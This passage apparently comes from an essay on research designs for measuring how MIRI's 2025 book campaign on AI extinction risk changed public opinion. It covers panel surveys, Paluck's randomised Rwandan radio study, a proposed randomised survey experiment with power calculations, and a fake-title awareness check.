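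To measure the effect of MIRI's campaign, a panel would have needed its first wave before May 2025, and Annenberg's began nine months later. Even a well-timed panel would not have established what caused a change in opinion. Researchers could have compared how opinions changed among people who came across the book between waves and people who did not. But someone whose worry was already growing in October, because of a frightening story about chatbots, would be more likely than others to buy the book in November. The panel would then make it look as though the book had caused the growing worry.

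**Offering the message at random.** If researchers choose at random who gets the book or an interview, growing worry has no influence on who receives it. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009) describes how the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck used this approach in Rwanda to evaluate a radio soap opera meant to encourage reconciliation after the genocide. She randomly assigned communities to listen to either that programme or a soap opera about health, and followed them for a year.

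At the end, listeners to the reconciliation programme differed from the comparison group in what they thought others around them considered acceptable, and in some behaviour, such as how openly they voiced disagreement. The programme did little to change their personal beliefs. That pattern would matter for MIRI, which also wanted to reduce people's fear of looking silly. Paluck's comparison group also heard a soap opera, so the pleasure of listening to a story together every month could not explain the difference.

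In August 2025 MIRI advertised its publisher's Goodreads giveaway of 50 advance copies. Goodreads picks winners at random from the people who enter, so the losers were a fair comparison group for measuring the book's effect on opinion. Nobody seems to have surveyed either group, and with only 50 winners, a survey would have had a good chance of detecting a difference between them only if it was about 20 points or more.

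No one appears to have applied any of these designs to the whole campaign. The Harvard survey came closest, but it had no comparison group, and the randomised experiments tested other texts.

### An experiment MIRI could have run

A workable study would have started in early September 2025, with a pollster interviewing about 8,600 adults. The pollster would have asked them YouGov's question about concern over the end of the human race, whether they supported an international ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and whether they would feel embarrassed to raise the subject with friends. The last question would have tested for the kind of change Paluck found.

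The pollster would then have split the sample at random, offering half $15 to watch an hour-long interview with Soares or Yudkowsky and the other half $15 to watch the same host interview someone about another subject. A month later, the pollster would have asked everyone the same questions again, including those who ignored the offer. Leaving those people out would have reintroduced self-selection, since the people who watched to the end would have been more interested.

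The sample has to be large because the effect is likely to be small. Suppose that half of those offered the interview watch it, and that a month later it has made 5% of those viewers newly concerned about extinction. The difference among everyone offered the interview is then 2.5 points. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would normally require about 6,200 people in each half of the sample. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer removes much of the noise, so about 4,000 in each half would be enough if first and second answers are about as closely related as they were in Annenberg's panel. Allowing for 7% of people to drop out between waves, as they did in that panel, brings the starting sample to 8,600. The survey might have cost around $100,000, a small fraction of MIRI's $7.1 million budget that year.

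The experiment would show how much the message changes people who hear it, but not how many heard it on their own. For that, the follow-up would include a question to the 4,000 who had not received the offer:

> Have you heard of any of the following? *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book; *AI 2027*, an online scenario; a statement by scientists and public figures calling for a prohibition on superintelligence; [an invented book title].

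The invented title measures how many people claim to know a book that doesn't exist. If 6% claimed to know the real book and 4% the invented one, probably only about 2%, give or take a point, had heard of the real one. Asking about the rivals in the same list would show how many people had come across the book but none of the rivals, which is as close as a survey can get to separating MIRI's audience from everyone else's.

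The direct effect is the share of adults who saw the message multiplied by the share of those adults whose answers it changed. If 2% of adults had seen the message and it changed the answers of 5% of them, national concern would rise by 0.1 percentage points, or about 260,000 adults. That would be an overestimate if most of the 2% had seen only the title.

The experiment would miss people persuaded by Bannon or a newspaper columnist who had heard the argument from MIRI, because both halves of the sample would hear from these figures. A researcher could capture some of this indirect effect by randomising places, for example by advertising the interviews heavily in a random half of the country's television markets and comparing opinion there with opinion in the other half. The comparison would include the influence of local journalists and neighbours, but not of national figures such as Bannon,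 who broadcasts everywhere.

The only way to find out what changed prominent people's minds is to ask them. The Future of Life Institute presumably knows which prominent people it approached for its 2023 letter and again in 2025. Those who refused in 2023 and signed in 2025 may have changed their minds, and a researcher could ask each of them when that happened and what they had read or heard by then. People's memories of why they changed their minds are unreliable, especially when a famous book offers a flattering explanation, but researchers could check them against emails and earlier interviews. A few dozen such accounts would help more in estimating the one-in-ten chance in the Bannon example than another national poll could.
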